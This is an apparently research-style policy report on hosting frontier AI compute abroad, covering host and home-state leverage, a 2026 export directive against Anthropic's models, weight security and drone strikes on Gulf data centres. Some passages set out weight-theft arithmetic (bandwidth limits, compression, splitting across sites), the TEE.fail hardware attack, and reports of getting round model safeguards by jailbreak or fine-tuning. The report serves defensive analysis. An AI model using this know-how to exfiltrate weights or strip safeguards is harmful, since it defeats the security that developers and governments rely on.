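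The Chip Security Act would direct BIS to require some form of location tracking for exported advanced chips. An undated law-firm advisory on Mondaq, written before the November rule, says that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the bill and that the Senate's annual defence bill included a version of it. The Act would make smuggling harder but would do little about renting. The Shanghai company's chips in Johor are at the location the exporter declared, so they would pass every location check.

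Someone, preferably not paid by the operator, therefore has to combine the customer checks with records of use. That could be a Malaysian regulator or an auditor whom both governments accept. A determined front company could still evade detection for a while, but it would have to maintain a plausible business as well as pay for the chips.

### A ministry wants a surveillance system

Suppose the UAE's interior ministry has rented a tenth of a Microsoft data centre in Abu Dhabi, under a contract that includes use of an OpenAI frontier model. The ministry wants to use the model to search phone records and camera footage for people who criticise the government. Microsoft finds out and refuses to run the project.

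The police can enter the building, but they can't log in to the machines. The ministry's claim to its share of the compute is more useful. If the contract reserves the chips for any purpose that is legal in the UAE, Microsoft may be in breach, and a court could award damages or order it to restore the service. More likely, the contract contains Microsoft's usual rules on acceptable use, and the company may refuse. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians.

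Microsoft's objection is strongest where its own staff, or a model it supplies, would do the surveillance. It is weaker if the ministry only wants to rent chips and run its own software on them. A host that has provided the land and power for a data centre will not readily let a foreign company decide which police work is acceptable. The contract should at least list the uses that the operator may refuse and name an arbitrator for disputes.

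The ministry could also bypass Microsoft by buying a few hundred chips, putting them in its own building and running a model whose weights a developer has published. As a government agency, it is exempt from the licence requirement under the July 2026 rule, and the November control doesn't apply because the customer is not from a restricted country. The ministry would lose access to OpenAI's model and perhaps be delayed by several months, but a system that searches camera footage doesn't need the best model.

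Refusing would keep Microsoft out of the project but would not protect the people under surveillance. The US government could try to protect them by making chip sales to Emirati agencies conditional on how the agencies use the chips. It would first have to bring back a licence requirement, because the conditions would be attached to a licence and exempt sales don't need one. It would also need a way to find out what the interior ministry was running on its own premises.

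## Dependence: who can cut off whom

Regardless of the contract's terms, the host state can usually cut off a data centre's electricity, and the home state can usually cut off its supply of chips and models. A threat to do so is credible only if the side making it can bear the consequences. Each side's dependence is therefore how much it would lose if the other side ended the arrangement, relative to how much the other side would lose by ending it.

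If Norway closed the data centre that Microsoft rents near Narvik, Microsoft would have to find computing capacity elsewhere, and Norway would lose some revenue and frighten other investors. Neither loss would be enormous. If American cloud companies stopped serving Norway, many offices would lose their email and files within the hour, while the companies would lose a small market. Norway depends on them much more than they depend on Norway, and hosting a data centre barely changes that.

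### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon used the term "obsolescing bargain" for the way bargaining power shifts from a foreign company to the host government once the company has built something. Before the company invests, governments compete for it with low taxes and generous terms. Afterwards it can't move its mine or refinery elsewhere, so the host can demand higher taxes, a share of the ownership or eventually the whole plant. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes this as the best-known model of relations between multinational companies and host governments, and says the company's assets become "hostages".

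Copper mining in Chile is the classic case. American companies built the largest mines, and Chileans learned to run them. The state bought majority stakes in the late 1960s. In 1971 it took over the rest and, after deducting what it considered excess profits, offered nothing for the biggest mines.

A state that hosts a foreign data centre has similar tools. In a power shortage, it can put the site last in line for electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month, so each day without power would cost it more than $6 million. The host can also refuse a permit for the second phase of a campus after the developer has planned its next model around that phase. Brookings adds that local law may let a government compel a company to change its operations, and that a host could use its leverage in an unrelated diplomatic dispute.

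The cost of leaving limits how much the host can tax the company. Suppose moving the machines to another country would put this site out of action for six months. The company would lose about $1.2 billion in revenue, plus the cost of the move. The host could in principle demand almost that total in special taxes before the company preferred to leave. If the company had nowhere else with enough electricity, the host could demand more.

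Seizure is the most drastic tool, and it works much less well on a data centre than on a copper mine. A seized mine can produce copper for decades, and the copper sells at the world price whoever digs it up. A seized cluster loses value quickly as better chips arrive. The new owner also needs spare parts, software updates and people who can keep thousands of chips working together. Nvidia would probably refuse to help, and the US government could forbid it from helping.

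Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, found a similar limit to Vernon's theory. He concluded that in industries with changing technology and global integration, the bargain obsolesces very slowly, and the company may even gain power over time. AI computing fits that description well. With each new generation of chips, the foreign company can again threaten to install them elsewhere. The host's position is strongest just after a large delivery, when the company has a lot to lose and the host does not yet need anything new.

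The power supply and the building last much longer than the chips, though. If electricity remains scarce elsewhere, a host can keep considerable leverage through several generations of hardware.

Bargaining power also depends on who paid. Vernon's investor was a foreign company that had sunk its own money into the site. In Saudi Arabia, Humain buys the chips and looks for American tenants. If a tenant leaves when its contract ends, the Saudis are left with an expensive building full of ageing machines. Here the host has made the investment that can't move, so the foreign company has the stronger position.

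### What losing a host would cost a developer

Suppose a developer has 20% of its compute in one host state, which closes the site overnight, and the developer gets nothing back. The remaining 80% of its capacity must grow by a factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25, to return to the original level. If the remaining capacity doubles every year, that takes log2(1.25) = 0.32 years, or about four months.

More generally, if a developer loses a share *s* and the rest of its capacity multiplies by *g* each year, the recovery takes log(1/(1 − *s*)) / log(*g*) years. The answer is quite sensitive to both numbers:

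| Share of compute lost | Remainder grows 100% a year | Remainder grows 50% a year | Remainder grows 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 months | 3 months | 7 months |
| 20% | 4 months | 7 months | 15 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 21 months | 46 months |

Even after the developer returns to its old level, it will reach every later level about four months behind its original schedule if its growth rate stays at 100% a year. That may not matter to a company two years ahead of its rivals, but a company with a three-month lead could lose it.

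The calculation also assumes that growth elsewhere continues as before. This would be wrong if the developer had planned most of next year's expansion in the same host state, or if several developers lost sites there and all wanted replacement chips at once. The calculation also treats all compute as interchangeable. If the lost 20% was the only cluster large enough to train the next model, and the other 80% was busy serving customers, the delay could be much longer than four months.

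The host's share of a developer's compute is therefore a decent first measure of its leverage. A developer with 2% of its compute in a country would recover from losing it in about eleven days at the faster growth rate. Most hosts are probably closer to this case, since all the countries outside the United States and China have only about 18% of the world's AI compute. Brookings is more concerned that training clusters could become concentrated abroad, as advanced chipmaking is in Taiwan, and that Washington would then have to promise to defend them.

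### Weaponized interdependence

The home state's leverage comes instead from its position in global networks. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized interdependence*, observe that many of these networks run through a few central points. They argue that a state with legal authority over one of these points, and suitable institutions at home, can use it against others, either by watching what passes through (the panopticon effect) or by shutting them out (the chokepoint effect). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as exploiting a position in a network to gain "a bargaining advantage over others".

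SWIFT is the Belgian-based system that banks use to send each other payment instructions. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury demanded records from SWIFT, which kept a copy of its data in Virginia. SWIFT later opened a data centre in Switzerland and stopped storing messages between European banks in America, so Washington had to negotiate with the European Union for access. But in 2018 SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks after the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran despite the European Union's opposition. Moving the servers had made it harder for Washington to read the messages, but it did little to reduce Washington's ability to have a bank cut off, because SWIFT and its member banks still needed the American financial system.

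### The directive of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations working on cyber defence could use it. Three days later, the company received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or re-exporting either model, or transferring it within a foreign country. It also covered "deemed exports", meaning the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, said the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access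 to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied to the company's own foreign employees. A German engineer on a work visa in San Francisco, for example, could no longer use a model running in Virginia.

Anthropic shut down both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic's older models stayed available. Businesses that used Fable 5 through the large cloud platforms lost it at the same time, because the duty to comply fell on Anthropic as the model's supplier.

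The two sides disagree about whether the order was justified. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House official, claimed this made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic says weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

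Access returned in stages. On 26 June a second letter allowed a list of named organisations, which Anthropic described as American, and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and computing power to test them.

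Foreign governments apparently had no say in the order. Even the rest of the American government had little. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). The think tank CEPA writes that the order angered Europeans and hurt defenders who had been using the models against hackers.

The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software is not an export. It also notes that the letter relied on a provision about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, to restrict foreigners from every country. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but a lawsuit takes months and Anthropic had to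 decide that evening.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, a draft that has not been peer reviewed, call the directive "a chokepoint being closed". They are right about the mechanism, since an official in Washington wrote to one company and users in every country lost the same product. The directive is a less convincing example of coercion between states, because the United States does not seem to have asked any foreign government for anything, and the concessions came from Anthropic. The chip approvals of November 2025 fit Drezner's definition better, since Washington reportedly held them back while it pressed the UAE about its investment pledges.

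Using this power also puts American developers' revenue at risk, because a growing part of it comes from foreign customers and each interruption gives them a reason to look elsewhere. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement partly because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American industry. This may give allies some protection against a years-long cut-off, but it did not prevent an 18-day one.

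### Would weights on the host's soil have helped?

Dutch customers would still have lost access to Fable 5 if Anthropic had been serving them from a full copy on machines in Amsterdam. The licence requirement covered re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so a copy already abroad was not exempt. Anthropic's staff would have shut it down from California.

Holding more weights abroad would not have put Anthropic on firmer legal ground either. The main objection to the order was that someone who sends a question and gets an answer never receives the technology itself, but this doesn't apply to someone who receives the weights. Rozenshtein calls weights "the cleanest fit" for export controls, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that access to them is probably a controlled release. The US government could fairly easily justify an order against sending the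 next model's weights to Amsterdam or letting a Dutch engineer handle them.

The result might have been different if the Dutch government had had a copy of the model it could run without Anthropic. The government would have needed its own chips, staff who could operate the model, and weights it could decrypt without a key held in California. Officials in The Hague could then have kept using the model for the 18 days, because the letter was addressed to Anthropic. The US government could have responded by withholding updates, the next model or new chips, and the Dutch copy would have been rather outdated after a year or two.

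Anthropic would be very unlikely to give a foreign state permanent possession of the weights, and the US government might well forbid it. Having the weights in the country also does not by itself give a host the practical ability to run the model, which it would need to withstand a cut-off.

### What hosts can do about it

A host can ask for *guaranteed access*. The guarantee has to come from the home state, because a developer can't honour a contract when its government forbids it to. It could follow the letter of 26 June, which exempted organisations by name. A host could ask Washington to put the host's cyber security agency and main hospitals on such a list in advance, and to give 30 days' notice before cutting off anyone else.

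The weakness is that the home state can break its word. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. Europe had been allied with the United States for decades but still built its own system, Galileo, because the Americans could deny others GPS in a crisis. American policy on AI is also erratic. According to The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026), President Trump said on 20 November 2026 that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, though the White House did not explain how he would stop them.

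A host might try to enforce the promise by making the data centre's power supply conditional on continued access to the model. This threat is weak against a developer that could replace the site's capacity in eleven days. It would also be odd to punish a company for obeying its own government.

*Inference under national control* means running models for government and essential services on domestic machines with domestic staff. Woodward and Rogoyski give an order-of-magnitude cost estimate of tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Many countries could afford that, but training a frontier model costs far more, and the cost rises every year. A national site would have kept working in June 2026 if it ran a model that no foreign company could switch off.

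The site would still depend on foreign chips. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a CNAS index in which about 70% of national AI projects had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. Installed machines would keep running after a cut-off until they broke, but the host could not easily add to or replace them. A licensed closed model would be vulnerable for the same reason as Fable 5.

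*Retained open weights* avoid that problem, because a host can keep a copy of a published model that nobody can switch off remotely. The host should keep the copy in its own storage and have enough chips to run it. The United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open models in July 2026, so a download site that works today may not be available in a crisis.

Chips limit which models a country can run. Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Storing them at one byte each would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips, and answering questions would take more. A country with only ordinary servers would have to use a much smaller model.

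Open models are also weaker at cyberattacks, where the gap may matter most. British and American government testers compared Kimi K3 with leading closed models on a simulated company network, in which a full attack took 32 steps. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models six or seven times in ten. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get that performance. Still, a country that relied on Kimi K3 to find weaknesses in its own networks would probably miss some that a better model could exploit. Woodward and Rogoyski think an older model is often good enough for sorting through security logs or deciding which software to patch first.

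The host also has to make the model safe to use. Gomes cites research by the UK AI Security Institute in which training on a few dozen examples removed a model's safeguards within minutes, so an employee with access to the weights could do the same. A developer that publishes this year's model may keep the next one closed, by choice or because its government requires it. Chinese open models protect a host from being cut off by Washington, but the host still depends on Beijing for the next version.

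*Pooled capacity* lets several states share a cluster that none of them could afford alone. The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, xAI's Colossus 2 site already has about 550,000 chips, so even five gigafactories together would be roughly the size of one American company's largest cluster. The chips would be imported, and European industry pays about twice the American price for electricity.

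Sharing a cluster also makes a state dependent on the country that hosts it. If Estonia paid for part of a site in France, it would no longer rely on Washington for that computing, but in a crisis French ministries might want the same machines. Estonia would be wise to keep a smaller cluster at home for urgent work.

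## Protecting model weights on foreign soil

A developer that loses a foreign cluster can rebuild the capacity elsewhere, given time, but it cannot undo the theft of its weights. Unlike someone who steals a chip, a thief who copies the weights can make more copies and sell them to anyone with the chips to run them. The developer may not notice the theft.

Leading models have leaked before. In February 2023 Meta began sharing the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them publicly online. RAND (2024), an American research organisation's study of how to protect weights, cites this leak and that of a model from the French company Mistral. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it and avoid the cost of training it. According to RAND, training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running such a model costs an estimated half a cent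 or less per 750 words.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual terms for weight security come from the same RAND study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. RAND sorted attackers into five groups by resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) for each.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Some of the measures |
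|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, ordinary cloud security |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted software for handling weights, two independent layers of security |
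| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an SL5 attacker can mount an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

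The numbered security levels are only approximate. RAND says its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so nobody can certify a data centre as SL3. Some of the experts thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state.

In 2024 RAND concluded that Security Level 5 (SL5) was not yet possible. The study's lead author, Nevo, later wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top state's best effort. He also criticised Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and wrote that OpenAI had promised no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Those policies date from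 early 2025, and both companies may have raised their standards since.

Anthropic uses its own scale. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced that Claude Opus 4 would be the first model the company released under its stronger standard, ASL-3, which is not the same as RAND's SL3. Anthropic designed ASL-3 to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not the most sophisticated state attackers. The public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets out the company's current goals, sensibly leaves out some details of its present protections to avoid helping attackers. This makes it hard for a host government to judge which of RAND's levels the company has reached.

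In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. Thiergart and colleagues, of a non-profit task force, published their draft standard in March 2026. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Security officials from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though not all contributors necessarily endorse the draft.

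### What changes when the site is abroad

RAND mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret, but warns that protecting weights will be significantly harder in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power on their own soil. A host's agents don't need to smuggle a device through customs or invent a false identity, because they can pressure the landlord, the phone company and the guards. The same security measures can therefore offer much weaker protection in one country than in another.

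*The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts press reports that the Emirati government and a company called DarkMatter spent years hacking journalists and activists. DarkMatter broke up after a scandal in 2019, and G42, whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, reportedly absorbed much of it. A developer that puts weights in a G42 building can't safely assume that G42 would resist Emirati intelligence services.

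Staffing a secure site is difficult even in the home country. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues would let only people with the highest internal clearance enter the secure area unescorted, and would always have two of them present. If the site never closes, that takes 336 working hours a week, or at least nine full-time people, not counting cover for holidays or time spent escorting visitors. Private companies can't search government files, so candidates would fill in a questionnaire modelled on the American government's, and the company would check their answers against sources it can lawfully use. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough against one of the most capable states.

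When a company vets local employees abroad, it may have fewer records to check, and the host's police could put pressure on those employees through their families. The company could send staff from home instead, but this costs more, and many hosts want the jobs to go to their own citizens.

Construction also creates opportunities for spies. In 1985 the United States stopped work on its new embassy building in Moscow after finding that Soviet workers had built listening devices into it. Americans later rebuilt the top floors with materials shipped from the United States, and the building did not open until 2000. Thiergart and colleagues borrow their construction rules from American intelligence facilities, including continuous walls without windows and shielding against stray radio signals. A developer that follows these rules abroad can't simply rent a hall from the local telecoms company,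 and it also has to check its suppliers, including those that provide the air conditioning.

Host governments can also demand help in secret, whereas a public court order at least gives the developer a chance to object. In early 2025 Britain reportedly issued a secret order requiring Apple to provide access to encrypted customer data, and Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users. An AI developer that received such an order could delete its weights from the country, but it might never learn of an order served on a local operator instead.

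The home state is also slower to respond abroad. With a warrant, the FBI can search a data centre in Virginia within hours, but it needs the UAE's permission to search one in Abu Dhabi. The draft SL5 standard would require guards to respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material was in the open, which only people already in the host country could do. Just Security adds that the July 2026 export rule may make theft in the Gulf harder to prevent, because it reduced the US government's visibility and legal authority there.

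An intruder with enough access to steal the weights may also be able to change them. Brookings lists covert manipulation of AI systems among the risks of overseas sites.

Many of these risks also exist in the United States. In 2024 prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer in California, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI infrastructure to a personal account. According to the indictment, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building so that he would appear to be at work while he was in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026. American intelligence agencies have lost hacking tools even though they spend far more on security than any AI company.

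RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, and most would also work against a data centre in Virginia. Bringing a model home protects it from the host's intelligence service and secret orders, but not from a bribed engineer or a flaw in the login software. Nevo thinks companies everywhere will spend too little on security, because they suffer only part of the harm from a theft and fear falling behind competitors who spend less.

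### Encryption, seals and isolated networks

A thief who steals an encrypted disk can't read the weights without the key. The developer can keep the key in its home country and release it over the network when a machine starts up. But chips can't practically run a large model on encrypted weights, so the weights have to be decrypted while the model runs.

Confidential computing is designed to keep the weights readable only inside the processor. Before the developer sends the key, the chip signs a message proving that it is genuine and is running approved software. It then decrypts the weights internally, where the machine's owner should not be able to read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw this as the next step in protecting weights, although in mid-2024 they thought it was not ready for routine use.

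Thiergart and colleagues find that gaps remain. Some protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor rather than on the AI chip, and manufacturers do not claim to stop physical attacks on the hardware. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from servers with recent Intel and AMD processors, and that could also undermine the proofs on which Nvidia's system relies. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a local operator routinely has.

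Tamper-evident hardware makes physical attacks riskier for the attacker. A seal shows that someone has opened a server, but only after the theft. A more advanced device is much more useful because it erases its keys when a sensor detects drilling. Thiergart and colleagues want this kind of protection around the chip's processing cores and memory. Manufacturers would need years to design it into new chips, and they could not add it to the Blackwell chips already in Abu Dhabi.

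A two-person rule stops a bribed technician from copying a disk alone. It does little if the host state can threaten both technicians, so a developer could require that at least one comes from the home state and has no family in the host state.

Isolated networks keep out hackers who depend on the internet, but the Stuxnet worm still reached Iran's isolated uranium enrichment plant, probably on USB drives. Thiergart and colleagues would put the weights in a "weight enclave", a small network inside a larger isolated one. Each enclave would occupy a single building, run only code that the developer had tested and signed, and have a hardware limit on outgoing data. Larger transfers would have to leave on encrypted disks.

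A developer might be able to build such an enclave in Norway, but it could not serve Norwegian customers online, because the draft forbids any connection to outside networks. The draft is meant mainly for a developer whose models are close to automating AI research inside the company. RAND exempts models that serve customers from full isolation, but says more research is needed before they can meet SL5. For now, a foreign site that serves customers can't meet SL5.

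### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Limiting the rate at which data can leave a facility slows the theft of model weights because the files are large. Sending out a one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second but about 93 days at 1 megabit per second, which gives security staff a long time to notice. If the limit is built into hardware, a hacker who controls every computer in the building still can't raise it.

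The thief could shorten the 93 days by compressing the weights. If the file uses one byte per weight, storing each weight in half a byte would cut the time to about 46 days, with some loss of quality. If the model also runs at ten sites, each with the same limit, a thief who had broken into all of them could take a tenth of the file from each and have all of it in about nine days.

An inference site can't cut its outgoing traffic to almost nothing, because it has to send customers the answers they pay for. English text takes about six bytes a word, so a customer who receives 40 words a second uses roughly 1,900 bits per second. A site serving 100,000 such customers at once would need about 190 megabits per second for text alone, and far more for images or video. A thief who used all 190 megabits per second could copy out a terabyte of weights in about 12 hours, while one who used only 1%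 of it to stay hidden would need about seven weeks.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on outbound traffic. Some called them incredibly useful, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate work. Both could be right about different sites, because a research cluster with few outside users can operate under a very low limit but a busy inference site can't. Developers can reduce the traffic somewhat, for example by deleting the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave.

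Limiting outgoing data also doesn't protect secrets that people can remember. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that an employee can pass on some valuable research methods in a brief conversation. A developer that does frontier research abroad therefore has more to protect than one that only serves a finished model there.

### What visitors to a G42 data centre could see

In October 2024 American policy researchers, including the four CSIS authors, toured a 21-megawatt data centre in the UAE that G42 and its subsidiary Khazna had built for Microsoft. The companies said its security matched normal American commercial practice. G42's documents listed more than 100 controls from a US government catalogue, along with the conditions of American export licences and checks on customers, especially those who train frontier models. G42 also said it had scrapped Chinese equipment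 worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, and Microsoft officials said their staff had seen Huawei hardware being removed.

The paper reports no evidence against these claims and calls them plausible, but says they could not be fully verified. Whether a control works often depends on technical details that a list doesn't contain. A visitor can see guards and locked cages, but not who holds the encryption keys or whether someone has altered the software inside a server.

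They also doubted that commercial security in either the UAE or the United States would be enough to protect against an attack by a state, because it mainly addresses privacy and ordinary cybercrime.

The Emirati government paid travel costs for some of the delegation but did not fund the research. CSIS still advised Washington to "proceed with caution". One G42 executive complained that compliance costs were driving customers to less strict competitors, which gives G42 a reason to relax its controls when it can. The licence conditions CSIS described no longer apply to new shipments.

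### Which weights may go abroad

The Commerce Department dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on advanced closed weights, in May 2025. Developers therefore largely decide which countries to store their weights in, unless the government issues another order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has chapters on safety goals, risk reports and governance, but none on where the company may store a model. Anthropic does not publish all its security measures, so it could have an internal rule on this.

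Cloud companies' lists of available models are only a partial guide to where weights are stored. Amazon publishes which models its customers can use in each region, including Anthropic's, but it can pass a request from one region to another. The list therefore shows where customers can use a model, which may not be where its weights are. A developer could publish a simple rule, such as keeping every model's weights in the developer's home country for the first six months, without revealing anything about its security that would help an attacker.

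A developer with a new model could keep the weights at a few American sites and serve foreign customers over the internet, or it could send copies to any country with a site that meets a stated security level, such as SL4.

Keeping the weights at three sites leaves fewer copies to guard. RAND lists extra, less secure copies among its 38 routes to theft, and considers controlling the number of copies essential from Security Level 2 upwards. The developer could also concentrate its most trusted staff at those sites. Most foreign customers would notice only a slight delay, but a hospital that must keep its data in its own country would have to use an older model.

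A time limit would reduce this burden. One G42 executive told CSIS that the United States could hold back the newest chips for perhaps six months before exporting them. A developer could do the same with weights. After six months, a rival state might learn little from a stolen copy, although a criminal could still do a lot of harm with it.

Under a stated security level, a site in any country can qualify if its security is good enough, and a well-run site in Norway may be safer than a poorly run one in Texas. But it is hard to know whether a site meets the level. Under the draft SL5 standard, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager would approve the facility. A home government should want an outside team to regularly try to break in, with permission. The developer would also have to say whether a site at that level could withstand the host's own intelligence service.

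For now, models whose theft by a top state would be a disaster are better kept at a few domestic sites. The main reason is to limit the number of copies, so this argument would not justify spreading the same weights across thirty American data centres. Other models can be hosted abroad at SL3 or above if the developer could tolerate the host's intelligence service getting a copy. A developer could probably tolerate that for a model that answers customer complaints, but could not for one that can find unknown flaws in the software that runs power grids, even if the host is a close ally.

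## Physical attack on hosted data centres, and who defends them

On 1 March 2026, the second day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE. Another landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, this was the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, one of the few companies that run data centres on the largest scale.

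Amazon divides its cloud into regions, and each region into "availability zones", which are separate groups of data centres. A service that runs in two zones should keep working if one of them has a fire. The drones knocked out two of the UAE's three zones at once and impaired one in Bahrain. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this defeated the standard recovery plans. Banking and food-delivery apps stopped working across the UAE, and EnterpriseAM's website went down. For the first 24 hours, Amazon said only that "objects" had caused "sparks and fire", according to EnterpriseAM.

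Bahrain lost a second zone in April, which took the whole region offline. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that Amazon concluded in September that it could not restore data customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. Most customers had already moved elsewhere. Amazon was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

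Iranian state television said the aim of the March strikes was to "identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work, but did not explain how the strikes would do that. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* suggests more practical aims, such as hurting America's Gulf allies and using up their air-defence missiles.

On 21 July Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed a further strike, saying that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain. Altawell (2026), in *Iran's IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, notes that nobody could independently verify this. Daily Pakistan's *Amazon Web Services' Cloud Infrastructure in Bahrain comes under Iranian Strikes* (2026) reports that the stated reason was retaliation for an American attack on an unfinished Iranian nuclear power plant.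 Days later the Guard claimed to have destroyed another Amazon building there, which it said was used to gather intelligence for the American military (Newsit's *Φρουροί της Επανάστασης* (2026)). Just Security treats the first July strike as fact. Amazon's Bahrain region had been offline since April, so customers would have noticed little difference either way.

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, with a map of the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". Two people confirmed the site's location to Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, carried by The Straits Times). The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has repeatedly attacked.

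Construction in the Gulf had mostly continued as of late October, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). But some international developers' boards had become more cautious about new investment, and there was still no lasting peace agreement.

### How a data centre fails

A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips draws roughly 120 kilowatts, nearly all of which turns into heat. That is enough to warm 100 litres of water by about 17°C a minute. An attack that stops the pumps or chillers can therefore force the machines to shut down within minutes without damaging them directly.

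According to Brookings, losing cooling systems, transformers, or generators can take a large cluster offline. Many of these stand outdoors, and a large transformer can take more than a year to replace. Water used to put out fires also ruins electronics. Amazon reported structural damage, power failures, and water damage from fire suppression.

Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* (2026) relays a Business Insider report on an internal Amazon document about the damage. At the worst-hit site in Dubai, 14 server racks were out of service and the strike had affected five more. Water had also come in, and the cooling had failed. A large data centre can hold thousands of racks, so on these figures the drone directly disabled only a small part of the equipment but still closed the building. This was probably an early count, and the final losses may have been much larger.

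A training cluster is especially fragile because its chips all work on one job, so losing one hall can stop the whole run. Developers save the weights regularly, so a strike would probably erase only hours of training, but the developer would need another large cluster to continue. Firefighters and repair crews would also enter a building that held the weights, so the developer should be able to withdraw the encryption keys remotely.

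### What each defence protects

| Measure | What it protects | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading capacity over many sites | Most of the total capacity when an attack closes one site | Each individual site, and training runs that need one large cluster |
| Burial | Chips and stored data | Power lines, transformers and cooling equipment |
| Air defence | The whole site, including its staff | Sites that face too many drones or run out of interceptors |
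| Backup copies in another country | Data and weights | Computing capacity |

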